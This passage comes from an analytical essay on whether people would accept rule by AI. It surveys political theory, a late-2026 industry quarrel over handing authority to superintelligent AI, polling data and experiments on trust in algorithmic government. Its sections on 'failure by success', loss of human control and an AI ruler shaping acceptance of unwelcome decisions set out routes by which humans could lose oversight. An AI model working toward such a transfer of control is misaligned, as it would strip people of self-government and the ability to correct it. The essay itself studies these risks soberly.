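# Would People Accept Rule by AI? Habituation, Propaganda and Resistance

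## What it would mean for people to accept rule by AI

Rule by AI means government in which artificial intelligence systems, rather than politicians, judges and officials, make the decisions that bind everybody else. Academics usually call it algocracy, or rule by algorithm. The legal philosopher John Danaher brought the word into political philosophy in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), borrowing it from the sociologist A. Aneesh, who had used it to describe how software steers people's work. Danaher worried mainly that even algorithms that decided well might use methods too complicated for citizens to follow or take part in, and he doubted that a government relying on such methods could stay legitimate.

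No society has lived under rule by AI. Ted Lechterman, a philosopher at IE University, recounts in Interaksyon's *Could AI replace politicians?* (2026) that a chatbot named Alisa challenged Vladimir Putin for the Russian presidency in 2017, and that another named Sam ran for office in New Zealand. Neither came close to power. AI systems have since become far more capable, and some of the people who build them now say they expect a transfer of authority to AI.

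### How much to hand over

Delegation means handing a decision to an agent, with or without a way to take it back. It comes in degrees. An imaginary city office that pays housing benefit can illustrate them.

1. AI advises an official. Software reads an application and suggests an amount. A caseworker decides.
2. AI decides, with human review. The software issues the decision. Caseworkers check a sample and hear every appeal.
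3. AI decides alone in one field. The software grants, refuses and cuts the benefit, and a second AI system hears the appeals. The city council still writes the rules on who is entitled to what.
4. AI sets the rules everyone lives under. An AI system determines who deserves support at all, how much tax pays for it, and what happens to people who refuse to pay. No council can overrule it.

An AI-governed society is one in which AI systems make binding public decisions that no human body routinely reviews or can easily reverse. The last case meets this definition, but a society could also meet it by letting AI decide alone in housing, then in tax, policing, hospitals and schools, without anyone ever voting for AI to set the rules.

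The steps are also less distinct in practice. If a caseworker handles two hundred files a day and approves every suggestion the software makes, the software is nominally an adviser but in effect makes the decisions. Some proposals also fit the scale badly. The physicist César Hidalgo wants each citizen to give an AI agent their political preferences and let the agents negotiate and write the laws. AI would then write the rules, but each citizen would have instructed one of the agents. Lechterman objects that the experts who design the algorithms would hold the real power, and that voters would then have to authorise those experts, which would bring back the representatives Hidalgo hoped to remove.

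People could also lose control without handing it over. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom Castro (2026) quotes in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, fears that within five to twenty years nobody will understand finance, politics or science any more. Parliaments would still meet, but their members would vote on things they could not understand.

### Accepting, obeying and having no choice

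Suppose an AI system sets each household's water ration during a drought, and three neighbours all stay under the limit. Maria thinks the system has the right to set the ration, or at least that somebody has to and the system is good enough. Tom thinks it is outrageous that the system sets it, but he complies to avoid a large fine. Ines lives in a newer house, where the meter shuts off the water once the ration runs out, so she can't exceed it whatever she thinks of the system. An official who saw only the meter readings would conclude that all three were satisfied with the arrangement.

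Maria accepts the authority, meaning that she judges it rightful or at least tolerable. Tom only complies, which means he obeys for whatever reason, such as fear, habit or the lack of an alternative. Maria complies too, but she would still have a reason to obey if the fines ended. Ines's plumbing makes it impossible for her to resist, so nobody can tell from what she does whether she agrees with Maria or with Tom.

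They differ in what they would do if their circumstances changed. Tom would water his roses if the fine were abolished, while Ines's view of the ration would affect how much water she used if her house had a manual valve. Rulers seldom make such changes to find out whether people would still comply, and a ruler who suspects they wouldn't has good reason not to try.

Real attitudes can be harder to sort than these. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) describes a man who works at one of the large AI companies and expects a benevolent AI to rule humanity permanently. He told her this was not his preferred outcome, but he thought it was too late to stop superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability), and he feared human extinction more. He accepts rule by AI in the sense that he finds it tolerable next to the alternative he has in mind. A survey could easily record him as a supporter, even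 though he would probably stop tolerating it if someone showed him a better option.

### What could make an AI ruler legitimate

Social scientists mostly use "legitimacy" to mean the belief among the governed that an authority has the right to rule. Philosophers also use it to mean actually having that right. A population may believe that a ruler has the right to rule even if the ruler does not.

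The German sociologist Max Weber, writing in the early twentieth century, distinguished three grounds for believing that a ruler has a right to be obeyed. Under traditional authority, people obey because the arrangement has always existed. Under charismatic authority, they obey a leader whom they credit with extraordinary gifts. Under legal authority, they obey whoever holds an office under rules they regard as valid, and only within those rules.

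A new AI ruler would have no tradition behind it, though it would acquire one if it lasted long enough. It could have charisma, even if the word may seem wrong for a machine. Teslo's acquaintances in San Francisco speak casually of an "AI God", and a system that cured diseases no doctor could cure would inspire some awe. Weber thought charisma an unstable basis for rule, because the leader has to keep proving the gift and followers leave when the successes stop. An AI ruler that relied only on its feats would likewise risk losing its followers after its first conspicuous disaster.

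Legality seems the easiest basis for claiming that AI rule is legitimate. A parliament could pass a statute that puts an AI system in charge of housing benefit, and the courts could uphold it. Weber saw bureaucracy as the purest form of legal rule and thought it essential that bureaucracy be impersonal, so that the same file gets the same answer whoever brings it in. Software suits that ideal fairly well. The claim weakens once AI sets the rules for everyone. Legal authority binds the ruler as well as the ruled, so if a system makes every rule and answers to no court or council, its only claim to legality is the vote that installed it. After fifty years, most of the people living under it would have had no part in that vote. Old constitutions also govern people who never voted on them, but those people can usually amend them.

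Weber's grounds leave out whether the ruler governs well. The political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished between legitimacy from procedure (the people affected had a say) and legitimacy from results (the decisions serve them). Elected governments normally claim both. An AI ruler would rely heavily on results, and the argument for it is that human input is unnecessary if machines reliably make better decisions.

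David Estlund, a political philosopher on whose work Danaher built, offered a reply before the current AI systems existed. He was arguing against rule by the wise, and pointed out that being right does not make anyone the boss. A doctor may know better than I do what I should eat, but that does not entitle her to lock my fridge. Dean Ball, who heads a team at OpenAI, applies the same thought to machines in Hyperdimensional's *The Silent Consensus*. He writes that he does not lose his standing as a citizen because his neighbour has better judgement, and he sees no reason why a more intelligent machine should change that.

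I think of this as an argument about right, and as such it seems strong.

 It does not settle what people would come to believe, and plenty of rulers have lived for decades on prosperity alone.

### Why the many obey the few

Behind all this is an older puzzle. Rulers are few and their subjects are many, so why do the many put up with it?

Étienne de La Boétie, a French magistrate, took up the question as a very young man in his *Discourse on Voluntary Servitude*, around 1550. He observed that a tyrant has only two eyes and two hands, and that every other eye and hand he uses belongs to the people he oppresses. They could bring him down without attacking him if they stopped serving him. La Boétie thought they keep serving mainly out of custom. The first generation obeys because it has lost a fight, but the next has never known anything else and obeys willingly. The other causes he gave included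 public amusements and a chain of profit, in which a handful of men gain directly from the tyrant, hundreds gain from them, and thousands gain from those hundreds.

The Scottish philosopher David Hume gave a different answer in *Of the First Principles of Government* (1741). He reasoned that because force is always on the side of the governed, rulers have only opinion to support them. This applied even to despots. A sultan might force his unarmed subjects to obey, but he needed the good opinion of his own guards. Hume divided the opinion that supports rulers into opinion of interest, which is the sense that this government is as good as any other the country could easily get, and opinion of right.

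If La Boétie is correct, people should become more accepting of an AI ruler over time, especially the generation that grows up under it. On Hume's account, the ruler would still depend on some people's belief, at least that of the people who carry out its orders. In *These Parchment Barriers*, Dean Ball cites Hume and suggests that AI may remove even this need, because machines could replace the soldiers, taxpayers and clerks on whom every state so far has depended.

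### The dispute of November 2026

In November 2026 the companies that build the most capable AI systems began to quarrel publicly over "handover". Parekh (2026), in *AI: 'Handoverism'. Who Wants to Hand AI the Keys?*, describes this as humanity giving up control of its future peacefully and by choice. Teslo quotes the writer Scott Alexander, who argues for one version of the idea. If people built a godlike AI and were satisfied that it was fully aligned, meaning that it shared human interests, he would rather let it choose the direction for itself and for humanity. Teslo asks how anyone could establish that an AI was fully aligned, and what part the consent of most of humanity would play.

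Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had already spoken against the idea. He called a cure for cancer in exchange for all agency and control "a terrible sales pitch", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to 'surrender' free will to AI*. EconoTimes' *Altman Says People Should Keep Control as AI Capabilities Advance* (2026) reports that on 18 November he warned that control could pass to AI by accident as well as by design. Four days later Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, wrote that nobody should be okay with handing over society. The fuller text in Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* adds that avoiding this would probably require the whole industry to leave its default path.

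Then, on 25 November, the news site Axios published Mills's *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported a consensus among some employees of Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude, that humanity will, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. They argue that people should drive much less once statistics show that self-driving cars are safer than human drivers. Likewise, once AI can prevent disasters better than any human, they think refusing to give it control becomes irrational, perhaps even unethical.

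The comparison works better for cars than for governments. Nearly everyone agrees that fewer deaths per mile is an improvement, so people can use statistics to judge which driver is better. A government spends much of its time on questions where people disagree about what counts as an improvement, such as how much growth to give up for cleaner air, and they can't settle those by looking at a safety record.

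Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied the same day in a post that NDTV Profit printed in full. He called it absurd to suggest that he favours surrendering free will to AI. He wrote that advocates of autocracy have promised faster and better decisions since antiquity, and that even if they were right, nobody should trade legitimacy or self-determination for efficiency. He said this argument "applies word for word against governance by AI". He also accused his critics of confusing AI that runs the world with AI that does a task from start to finish, such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug, about which his view is mixed. He said rival companies sell much the same automation while repeating slogans about human control.

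Not everyone believed Amodei's disavowal. Mills had quoted his remark from February that in "life-critical, safety-critical cases" society would want to turn decisions over to AI, though she also quoted him saying that people will often want to stay in charge even where they make worse decisions. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thinks it reasonable to infer from Amodei's writing that he supports handover, and points to more explicit statements by other leaders at Anthropic. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Being Against Handoverism*, finds the reply consistent with Amodei's public record and the Axios framing uncharitable. He criticizes the whole industry because the companies know that handover is unpopular and none of them has a workable plan for avoiding it. Garrison Lovely makes a different objection in Obsolete's *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception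 of Democracy*, arguing that a democratic process would begin by asking whether to build such machines at all.

Altman, Wang and Amodei disagree less about how much to delegate to AI than their quarrel suggests. All three reject a world in which AI sets the rules, and all three work for companies whose products take over more and more whole tasks. It is still disputed whether delegating those tasks leads to rule by AI. Ball argues that it can, because each decision to delegate may make sense on its own while the sum of them may still leave people without effective authority over their civilisation. Amodei's distinction between tasks and government works for the car and the cancer drug. It is harder to apply to a possibility he raised in a 2024 essay, which Mills cites, of an economy where AI systems distribute resources according to what they think worth rewarding in people. Deciding who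 gets what is a large part of what governments do, even if human values guide the distribution, as Amodei allowed they might.

Almost everyone debating rule by AI builds AI or writes about it for a living. The views of the people who would be ruled have so far appeared mainly in opinion polls. Whether they would accept AI rule depends on three questions. Would they consent at the start, knowing what they were handing over? If they did not consent, or were never asked, would they adjust once the system was in force? And if they later changed their minds, could they still refuse?

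## What people say about being governed by AI

Pollsters have asked people since at least 2019 whether they would let AI govern them, and have reported support ranging from 4% to 75%. Some of that spread comes from who answered, and a good deal comes from the questions, which differ in how much power the AI would get and what people could choose instead.

### The Global Dialogues

The *2025 Global Dialogues Index* sums up a year of international surveys by the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit that wants the public to have more say over AI. In those surveys, 58% of people trusted AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Only family doctors and public research institutions ranked above the chatbots. In Round 9 of the series, 36.6% agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their representatives.

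Yet when the project asked the Round 9 respondents how they would most like community decisions to be made, only 3.7% chose having an AI decide for them. About two thirds (65.8%) said AI should never decide the rules everyone lives under, even if it decides more accurately than humans, and 70.6% said it should never set a criminal sentence. In every demographic group, at least 45% agreed that humans should decide because they, unlike the AI, live with the consequences. Like Estlund's objection to rule by the wise, this reason applies even if the ruler decides well.

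These answers are more consistent than they first appear, because people can trust a chatbot without wanting it to govern them. In *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, the Collective Intelligence Project explains that it asked how far people trust chatbots to act in their best interests. A woman may believe that her dentist has her interests at heart and that her mayor does not, without wanting the dentist to run the town. Even if she thought the dentist would run it better, she might still want to vote on who does.

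The 3.7% figure for letting an AI decide is also easy to misread, because respondents could choose to decide for themselves. Almost half (49.7%) picked an AI that helps them understand the issues while they make the decision, and only 8.4% wanted another human to decide for them. Most respondents therefore didn't want either a human or an AI to decide for them, and among the roughly 12% who did, three in ten preferred the AI. Few governments let citizens decide everything themselves, and without that option the figure for AI would probably have been higher.

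Answers to another question in the same round also support this. A third of respondents would rather have an AI apply existing rules and answer quickly than have a longer meeting in person. That is close to letting AI decide alone in one field, under rules that people wrote. Far fewer (13.5%) would base new policies or rules on common ground that an AI had identified.

The project recruited its 1,103 respondents through Prolific, which pays people to take part in studies. They came from 69 countries, with an average of about sixteen people per country, so Round 9 can't be used to compare countries. Two thirds were under 35, and the group leaned urban and digitally engaged. Such people probably use chatbots more than their neighbours do, which may raise the trust figures. If so, the 3.7% is even more striking. We can still learn little from it about people without reliable internet access,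 whom the project could not reach.

### The questions side by side

Other pollsters worded the choice quite differently. IE University's *One in four Europeans favor Artificial Intelligence making policy decisions over politicians* (2019) covers eight European countries. In 2021 the university tried a new question in eleven countries, including China and the United States. *Democracy by algorithm?* (Pickering, Hansen and Sunahara, 2025) analyses 990 British and 2,117 Japanese responses to a November 2024 survey. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* (2025) covers 1,496 likely US voters aged 18 to 39.

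| Poll | What people considered | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| IE University, 2019 | Letting an AI make important decisions about running their country | 25% of Europeans in favour |
| IE University, 2021 | Having fewer national MPs and giving the freed seats to an AI with access to people's data | 51% of Europeans in favour |
| Pickering and colleagues, 2024 | "AI or robots taking decisions for politicians" | Nearly four in five Britons "do not support at all" |
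| Rasmussen Reports, 2025 | Taking power from most human lawmakers and giving an advanced AI authority over most public policy | 41% of voters under 40 in favour, 49% against |
| Collective Intelligence Project, Round 9 | How they would most like community decisions handled, with an AI deciding as one option | 3.7% chose the AI |

Under the 2021 proposal, some MPs would have kept their seats and could perhaps have outvoted the AI, so people who liked the idea were approving something short of AI rule. IE University overstated the proposal when it announced that one in two Europeans wanted to replace their national MPs with robots.

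The two IE polls also differ on which countries are most favourable. In 2019 they were the Netherlands, Germany and the United Kingdom, where about one person in three preferred AI. Two years later, 69% of people in the UK, 56% in the Netherlands and 54% in Germany were against, as NBC Washington reported, while 66% of Spaniards and 59% of Italians were in favour. British support had hardly moved, from about a third to 31%. The published totals aren't enough to tell whether the new question appealed far more to southern Europeans than the old one had, or whether their opinions shifted a great deal during the pandemic.

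The American figure comes from a question with more framing. According to Rasmussen Reports' *Questions* (2025), respondents were first told that AI had made significant advances and that some people suggest giving it a more influential role. The question, which The Washington Times (2025) printed, begins "If AI continues to improve" and then refers to an "advanced" system. Respondents who agreed may have been endorsing a machine far better than any they had used. It is fair to ask about such a machine, since a future AI ruler would presumably be better, but the answers don't show whether people would accept rule by the AI they know.

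Another question in the same poll gives a sense of how much such framing can matter. Among voters aged 18 to 24, 40% would let an AI control all of the world's largest militaries for the stated purpose of reducing deaths from war. A few months later, Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that only 24% of American adults born between 1997 and 2008 supported a much smaller proposal, that the US military use AI to select targets, while 69% opposed it. The samples differ, and Quinnipiac's question did not mention saving lives. Still, the gap suggests that many young people in the first poll were mainly responding to the prospect of fewer deaths.

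The Heartland Institute (2025), the free-market think tank that sponsored the Rasmussen poll, called the result shocking, and its spokesman called the trend dangerous. The institute was not promoting AI government, but a large number also helps a sponsor that wants to raise an alarm. The result covers only likely voters under 40, so it does not represent Americans in general.

### Helping officials and replacing them

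Opposition is weaker when AI only assists. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies and found that people tend to support AI that adds to human abilities and distrust AI that replaces human judgement. On a scale from 1 to 5, British respondents in a survey by Pickering and colleagues gave an average of 2.12 to AI that helps MPs make better decisions and 1.40 to AI that decides for politicians. In Japan the averages were 2.48 and 2.21. Even assistance scored below the midpoint in both countries, and the gap between the two uses was much smaller in Japan.

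Americans are reluctant to let AI make decisions about individuals. *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge*, a Rutgers survey of 5,154 adults in July 2026, found that 26% would let AI assist with parole decisions and 34% with hiring. Fewer than one in ten would let it make the final decision without human supervision on parole, hiring, loans, college admission or priority for a medical procedure. Proof that AI is more accurate may not change this much. When Quinnipiac University asked people to suppose that an AI tool had been proven more accurate than a human at reading medical scans, only 3% said they would rely on the AI alone, while 81% wanted both the AI and a human.

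People may also accept AI having a minority say in political decisions. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy* (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026) cites a study in which more than 60% of participants would approve of giving AI a quarter of the weight in a decision and politicians the rest.

Polls like these leave people to imagine how an AI would make decisions. In an experiment in Germany in April 2019, Christopher Starke and Marco Lünich described specific procedures. They randomly assigned 572 people to read one of three accounts of how the European Union might set its annual budget. In the first, politicians decided, as they do now. In the second, an AI system decided alone, using all available data to deliver optimal results. In the third, the AI made suggestions and politicians passed the budget. Everyone saw the same pie chart of spending, so only the decision-maker differed. Participants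 then rated whether citizens had a say, whether the process was fair and appropriate, whether the budget would achieve its goals, and whether they accepted the decision.

AI deciding alone scored lower than politicians deciding alone on every measure. The gaps ran from about 0.2 to 0.5 points on a five-point scale, and the largest was on whether citizens had a say. Politicians working from AI suggestions scored about as well as politicians alone on everything except citizens' say. They scored between 0.2 and 0.4 points higher than AI alone on citizens' say, fairness and acceptance, with no reliable difference on whether the budget would achieve its goals. People therefore saw the process as only a little less legitimate when AI advised politicians and less legitimate still when AI decided alone, but differences of this size don't suggest outrage.

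The researchers had expected participants to rate AI above politicians on results, but participants rated it slightly lower. This matters because results are the main thing an AI ruler would have to offer. But the experiment predates ChatGPT, and its participants were volunteers, most of them with higher education. They also were not told what the AI would count as an optimal budget. People who had watched a system balance real budgets for ten years might rate it differently.

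Two larger surveys concern how governments use AI, not whether AI should govern. OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) draws on a 2025 survey across the organisation's mostly rich member countries, which asked people whether they were confident of six things, such as better services, lower costs and fair treatment. On average, 35% were confident of none of them and 22% of five or six. The 22% cannot be counted as supporters of AI rule, because one of the six was that humans would keep oversight and the final decision in critical areas. On that item, 37% were confident and 36% were not.

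In a September 2026 AP-NORC poll, about eight in ten US adults said it was extremely or very important for the government to keep AI under human control, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*. Democrats and Republicans mostly agreed on this.

### Who is more willing

Younger people and men tend to be more open to AI in government. In the OECD survey, 24% of people under 30 had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, compared with 41% of those aged 50 and over. More than 60% of Europeans aged 25 to 34 liked the 2021 proposal for AI parliamentarians, while most people over 55 rejected it. Among the young voters whom Rasmussen Reports polled, 46% of men and 37% of women would hand most policy decisions to AI.

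In the AP-NORC poll, however, people under 30 were more worried than people over 60 about how fast AI is developing. Across the OECD, highly educated people are less sceptical of government AI than people with little formal education. But in Britain and Japan, Pickering and colleagues found university graduates less willing to let AI decide in place of politicians, although British graduates were more willing to let it help MPs. People who know more about what AI can do may also think harder about who ought to decide.

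Opinion varies widely between countries, and a country's position depends on the question. In 2021, 56% of Estonians liked the idea of giving parliamentary seats to AI, but in the OECD survey of 2025, Estonia was among the countries where more than 40% of people had no confidence in any of the six outcomes. Support in 2021 was highest in China, at 75%, while 60% of Americans were opposed. A seat in China's legislature carries much less independent power than one in Congress, so Chinese respondents would arguably be giving up less power by handing seats to AI.

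### A wish for AI, or a protest against politicians

The people who commission these polls often interpret support for AI as dissatisfaction with existing government. Diego Rubio of IE University connected the 2019 result with growing mistrust of governments and politicians. His colleague Oscar Jonsson said in 2021 that belief in democracy had been declining for decades. Donald Kendal of the Heartland Institute described young voters as resigned, reasoning that institutions are already so broken that AI could hardly make things worse.

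If people support replacing politicians with AI as a protest, those who trust their government least should support it most. Pickering and colleagues asked the same people about both. In Britain, trust in government made no significant difference to support for letting AI decide. In Japan, people who trusted the government more were more willing to hand decisions over, which is the opposite of what we would expect from a protest. Pickering and colleagues also cite German research in which people with populist views, who tend to be angry at political elites, were sceptical of AI in politics, perhaps because they suspect that another elite would be running it.

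Low political trust in general doesn't seem to make people want AI to govern either. The British sample rated its trust in government at only 2.85 out of 7, but nearly four in five rejected AI decision-makers outright. About four in ten Americans in the AP-NORC poll trusted neither party on AI, yet a large majority wanted the government to control AI.

Party differences in the United States also weigh against reading support for AI rule as a protest. The Heartland Institute reported that 55% of young self-identified conservatives supported giving AI authority over most policy while a Republican was president. By August 2026, according to Rutgers, 56% of Republicans and 44% of Democrats were confident that AI would act in the public interest, roughly the reverse of late 2024. Conservatives can distrust Congress while liking the president, but if these answers were mainly a protest against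 whoever holds power, Democrats should have been the ones warming to AI.

A weaker version of the protest reading still holds. Disillusion with politicians can raise AI's score in polls that compare the two. In Round 9 of the Global Dialogues, 48.7% of respondents said that one of the main things keeping them from having a say in community decisions was that their view would not change anything. Some of them could easily believe that AI would decide better than their representatives without wanting it in charge. They seem to want more influence themselves.

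Some people may actually want AI to rule. They seem to be few when a poll offers human alternatives or names a concrete decision. The young Americans are the exception, with 21% strongly supporting handing most policy over to AI. Even if the wording accounts for half of that support, about one young voter in ten would still strongly favor the idea, which is more support than many new political parties can expect.

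Many other respondents may not have made up their minds. About a quarter of people in the OECD survey gave neutral or "don't know" answers on each outcome. IE's British results for 2021, 31% in favour and 69% against, include no undecided respondents, and Pickering and colleagues excluded them from the analysis. When Rutgers researchers asked Americans to judge whether twelve statements about AI were accurate, the average score was 48%, about the same as random guessing. People who know so little about AI are likely to rely on the wording of the question. Biały and colleagues add that research on public attitudes has paid almost no attention to artificial general intelligence, the sort of AI that could plausibly run a country.

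### From answers to behaviour

AI candidates have done worse in real elections than the more favorable polls would suggest. Gudiño-Rosero notes that candidates such as Sam and Alisa attracted more attention from the media than from voters. In Tama, a Tokyo suburb of about 150,000 people, an "AI mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. These results suggest that people are much more willing to tell a pollster they would like an AI politician than to vote for one. But they are a poor test of what people would do now, since both elections came before ChatGPT, and fringe candidates of any kind usually lose.

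People who say they would refuse can be just as unreliable. In the early 1930s, the American sociologist Richard LaPiere travelled around the United States with a Chinese couple, at a time of open prejudice against Chinese people. They stopped at about 250 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. When LaPiere later wrote to the same places, more than nine in ten of those that replied said they would not accept Chinese guests. The person who answered the letter may not have been the one who served the couple, but it is also easier to refuse someone by letter than in person.

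Many people also use AI despite having doubts about it. In the Quinnipiac University poll, 51% of Americans had used AI to research a topic, but only 21% thought they could trust its information most or almost all of the time. Rutgers found that 48% of people who use AI every day are worried about it, and that 31% of workers say their job requires it. Katherine Ognyanova, a co-author of the Rutgers report, explains that people adopt AI because it is useful, convenient or expected of them. Respondents who say AI should never make the rules may well mean it, but their answers are weak evidence that they would refuse to comply if it did. Unlike a pollster, an employer or housing office that brings in an AI system often doesn't ask people beforehand whether they consent.

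## How attitudes change once AI systems make decisions

Many people will first encounter AI in government after it has already decided something about them. Opinion surveys so far mostly suggest that acceptance falls as AI spreads, although it seems reasonable to expect people to get used to it, as most got used to online banking. Few of the people surveyed had knowingly lived under an AI's decisions.

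### Opinion after ChatGPT

*Reduced AI Acceptance After the Generative AI Boom* (Baumann, Urman and colleagues, 2025) compares two surveys of Swiss adults, one from before ChatGPT's public release in November 2022 and one from after it. The first covered 1,514 people in early 2022, and the second put the same questions to another 1,488 in July and August 2023. The questions covered seven decisions, including setting an insurance premium, granting a loan, choosing whom to interview for a job and releasing a prisoner. Averaged over all seven, the share who found it "not acceptable at all" for an AI to decide rose from 23.9% to 30.1%, and the share who wanted only humans involved rose from 18.0% to 25.5%.

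Support for a human who decides with AI advice fell only slightly, from 42.1% to 40.6%, while support for an AI that decides under human supervision fell more, from 30.0% to 26.1%. Only 7.9% had initially wanted the AI to decide alone, so support for that option had little room to fall.

By the second survey, 45% of respondents had tried ChatGPT and only 4% had never heard of it, but this doesn't show that using it made people view AI less favourably. Swiss news coverage of AI roughly tripled over the period, and Baumann and colleagues suspect that stories about chatbots' errors and biases contributed to the decline. They weighted both samples to match the Swiss population, so opinion probably did shift. But they surveyed different people each time, so nobody can trace how or why any one person's view changed.

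University graduates' acceptance of AI stayed fairly stable, while people with less education became more critical. Graduates probably use chatbots more, and if so, using them is unlikely to be what turned people against AI. It doesn't seem to have made graduates more accepting either. Using a chatbot to write a cover letter also doesn't teach someone what it is like to have an AI reject their job application.

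Longer-running surveys show a similar pattern. The Pew Research Center has regularly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned than excited. A little under 40% said it did in 2021 and 2022. The figure jumped to 52% in 2023 and was still 50% in 2025, although the share of Americans who had used ChatGPT had roughly doubled in those two years. Politics can also change opinion without any change in the technology. In the Rutgers surveys, Republicans overtook Democrats in their confidence in AI, and experience can hardly explain this because both groups use much the same products.

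### More trust and less control

People may also like what an AI system does for them and still feel uneasy that it is in charge. Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested this on 1,198 people in the United Kingdom. Each participant read three short descriptions of how the state might handle tax returns, welfare claims and bail. They saw one of five versions of each description, chosen at random.

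In one version human officials did the work, slowly and with some mistakes. In another an AI did it faster and more consistently. The remaining three repeated the praise for the AI and added a problem. For tax returns, these were the problems:

- The tax office had laid off so many auditors that it could no longer do without the AI. When the AI made errors with self-employed people's returns, nobody left in the office could find the cause.
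- Officials signed whatever the AI produced, and the AI also handled the first round of objections. Only people who went to court could get a human to look at their case.
- Nobody knew how the AI reached its decisions, because the manufacturer kept its methods secret.

After each description, participants used 1-to-7 scales to rate their trust in government and their sense that they and the country were losing control over important decisions.

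| Version | Trust in government | Sense of losing control |
|---|---|---|
| Human officials | 3.2 | 4.1 |
| AI, benefits only | 3.7 | 4.5 |
| AI the state cannot do without | 2.7 | 5.4 |
| AI whose decisions are hard to challenge | 2.8 | 5.4 |
| AI whose decisions nobody can explain | 2.7 | 5.4 |

Reading about an efficient AI raised trust by half a point but also made people feel less in control. When the description included one of the problems, trust fell to about half a point below its level under human officials, and the sense of losing control rose by more than one point. Of those who had read only about the benefits, 23% wanted the government to use more AI, while between 66% and 71% of those who had also read about a problem wanted it to use less.

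I think some of the gain in trust came from the comparison with the human office, which was described as slow and prone to mistakes. Almost any competent replacement would have looked good beside it. The problems were also strongly worded (the tax version about appeals ends with a "dehumanised bureaucratic apparatus"), and no version had human officials making decisions that nobody could appeal or explain. People might have disliked that nearly as much. If so, much of the fall in trust would have little to do with AI.

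Trust in AI decisions may depend heavily on the alternative. For welfare, warnings about dependence or the lack of appeals did not reliably push trust below its level under human officials. Those officials took four to six weeks to process a standard application, and applicants in urgent need went without money in the meantime. Perhaps some participants thought a fast system they couldn't challenge was no worse than that.

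### Failure by success

Wuttke and colleagues use these results to support an argument they call "failure by success". A government gives AI some routine work, and the AI does it well. People are pleased, so the government hands over more and lets experienced staff go. Over time it loses the ability to check the AI's decisions or to take the work back. People then start to notice what they have given up, and they begin to lose trust in the government because of the same system that had made it more popular.

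The early rise in trust has some support, since participants trusted a government with efficient AI more. The later decline is a forecast, because participants only read about problems that might arise in the future. Reading in one paragraph that a tax office has lost its experts is very different from living through the loss over fifteen years, when someone whose refund arrives on time each spring may never learn that the auditors have gone.

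If the forecast is right, acceptance would be highest while delegation is still easy to reverse, and would fall once it no longer is. A government that relied on polls would see the drop too late to reverse the delegation easily. Even if most people wanted human offices back, they would keep complying because none remained to do the work.

### Seeing mistakes, and being able to correct them

People may lose confidence in an AI after watching it make a mistake. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey studied this in *Algorithm Aversion* (2015). In some of their experiments, participants used business students' applications to forecast how well the students had done on their course. They could stake a bonus on either a statistical model's forecasts or a person's. Participants who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it outperform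 the person. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a human who made the same mistake.

People don't necessarily distrust algorithms from the start. In *Algorithm Appreciation* (2019), Jennifer Logg, Julia Minson and Don Moore found that people often followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than from other people. Their participants generally had not seen the algorithm fail. An AI ruler might therefore begin with considerable trust and lose it quickly after a visible mistake, even if it made fewer mistakes than the officials it replaced.

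In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and his colleagues found that participants were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts. Letting them change a forecast by only a couple of points increased their willingness about as much as letting them change it further.

The participants in these experiments could choose whether to rely on the algorithm, which a person claiming housing benefit usually can't. Still, if the result carries over, governments could make AI decisions more acceptable by letting people correct them, which is encouraging. It is a little worrying that they could also gain much of the same acceptance by offering a right of correction so small that it almost never changes the outcome.

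People also judge decisions they dislike partly by how those decisions were made. In *AI and Collective Decisions*, Fulay, Ravi and colleagues (2026) presented 181 people with decisions they had opposed on matters such as the minimum wage. Those who first explored a display in which other participants talked about their own lives and views found the decisions more legitimate than did those who had not seen it. The AI in this study interviewed people and arranged what they said, but made no decisions. An AI ruler could presumably use such a display too, to make unwelcome decisions easier to accept.

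### Three scandals

Outside the laboratory, some automated decisions have caused enough anger to destabilize governments. The systems described below each made or shaped official decisions about very large numbers of people, so they are among the best available evidence of how people react, although none was anything like today's AI and one did little more than simple division.

In England, people turned against a grading algorithm within days. School exams were cancelled in 2020 because of the pandemic, so teachers predicted their pupils' grades, and the exam regulator Ofqual used a formula to adjust them, largely to fit each school's past results. On 13 August, nearly 40% of A-level grades came out lower than teachers had predicted. Pupils gathered outside the education ministry and chanted obscenities about the algorithm. On 17 August, the government went back to the teachers' grades.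 The prime minister, Boris Johnson, later blamed a "mutant algorithm", though the formula had done roughly what people had designed it to do.

Australia's Robodebt scheme ran for more than three years. It compared the income that welfare recipients had reported every two weeks with their yearly income in the tax records, often by dividing the yearly figure by 26. Suppose a student earned 13,000 dollars between July and December, then lost her job and claimed benefits from January to June, correctly reporting no income. The software would calculate that she had earned 500 dollars in every fortnight of the year, treat the 6,500 dollars assigned to January through June as undeclared income, and send her a bill. She would then have to prove that she owed nothing.

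Campaigners began collecting such stories online around the start of 2017, but the scheme continued until late 2019, when the government conceded in court that a debt calculated this way was unlawful. It later refunded more than 700 million Australian dollars. A royal commission in 2023 called the scheme "crude and cruel". Before the government's concession, hundreds of thousands of people had paid money they didn't owe, and a minister looking at those payments could have concluded that they accepted their debts.

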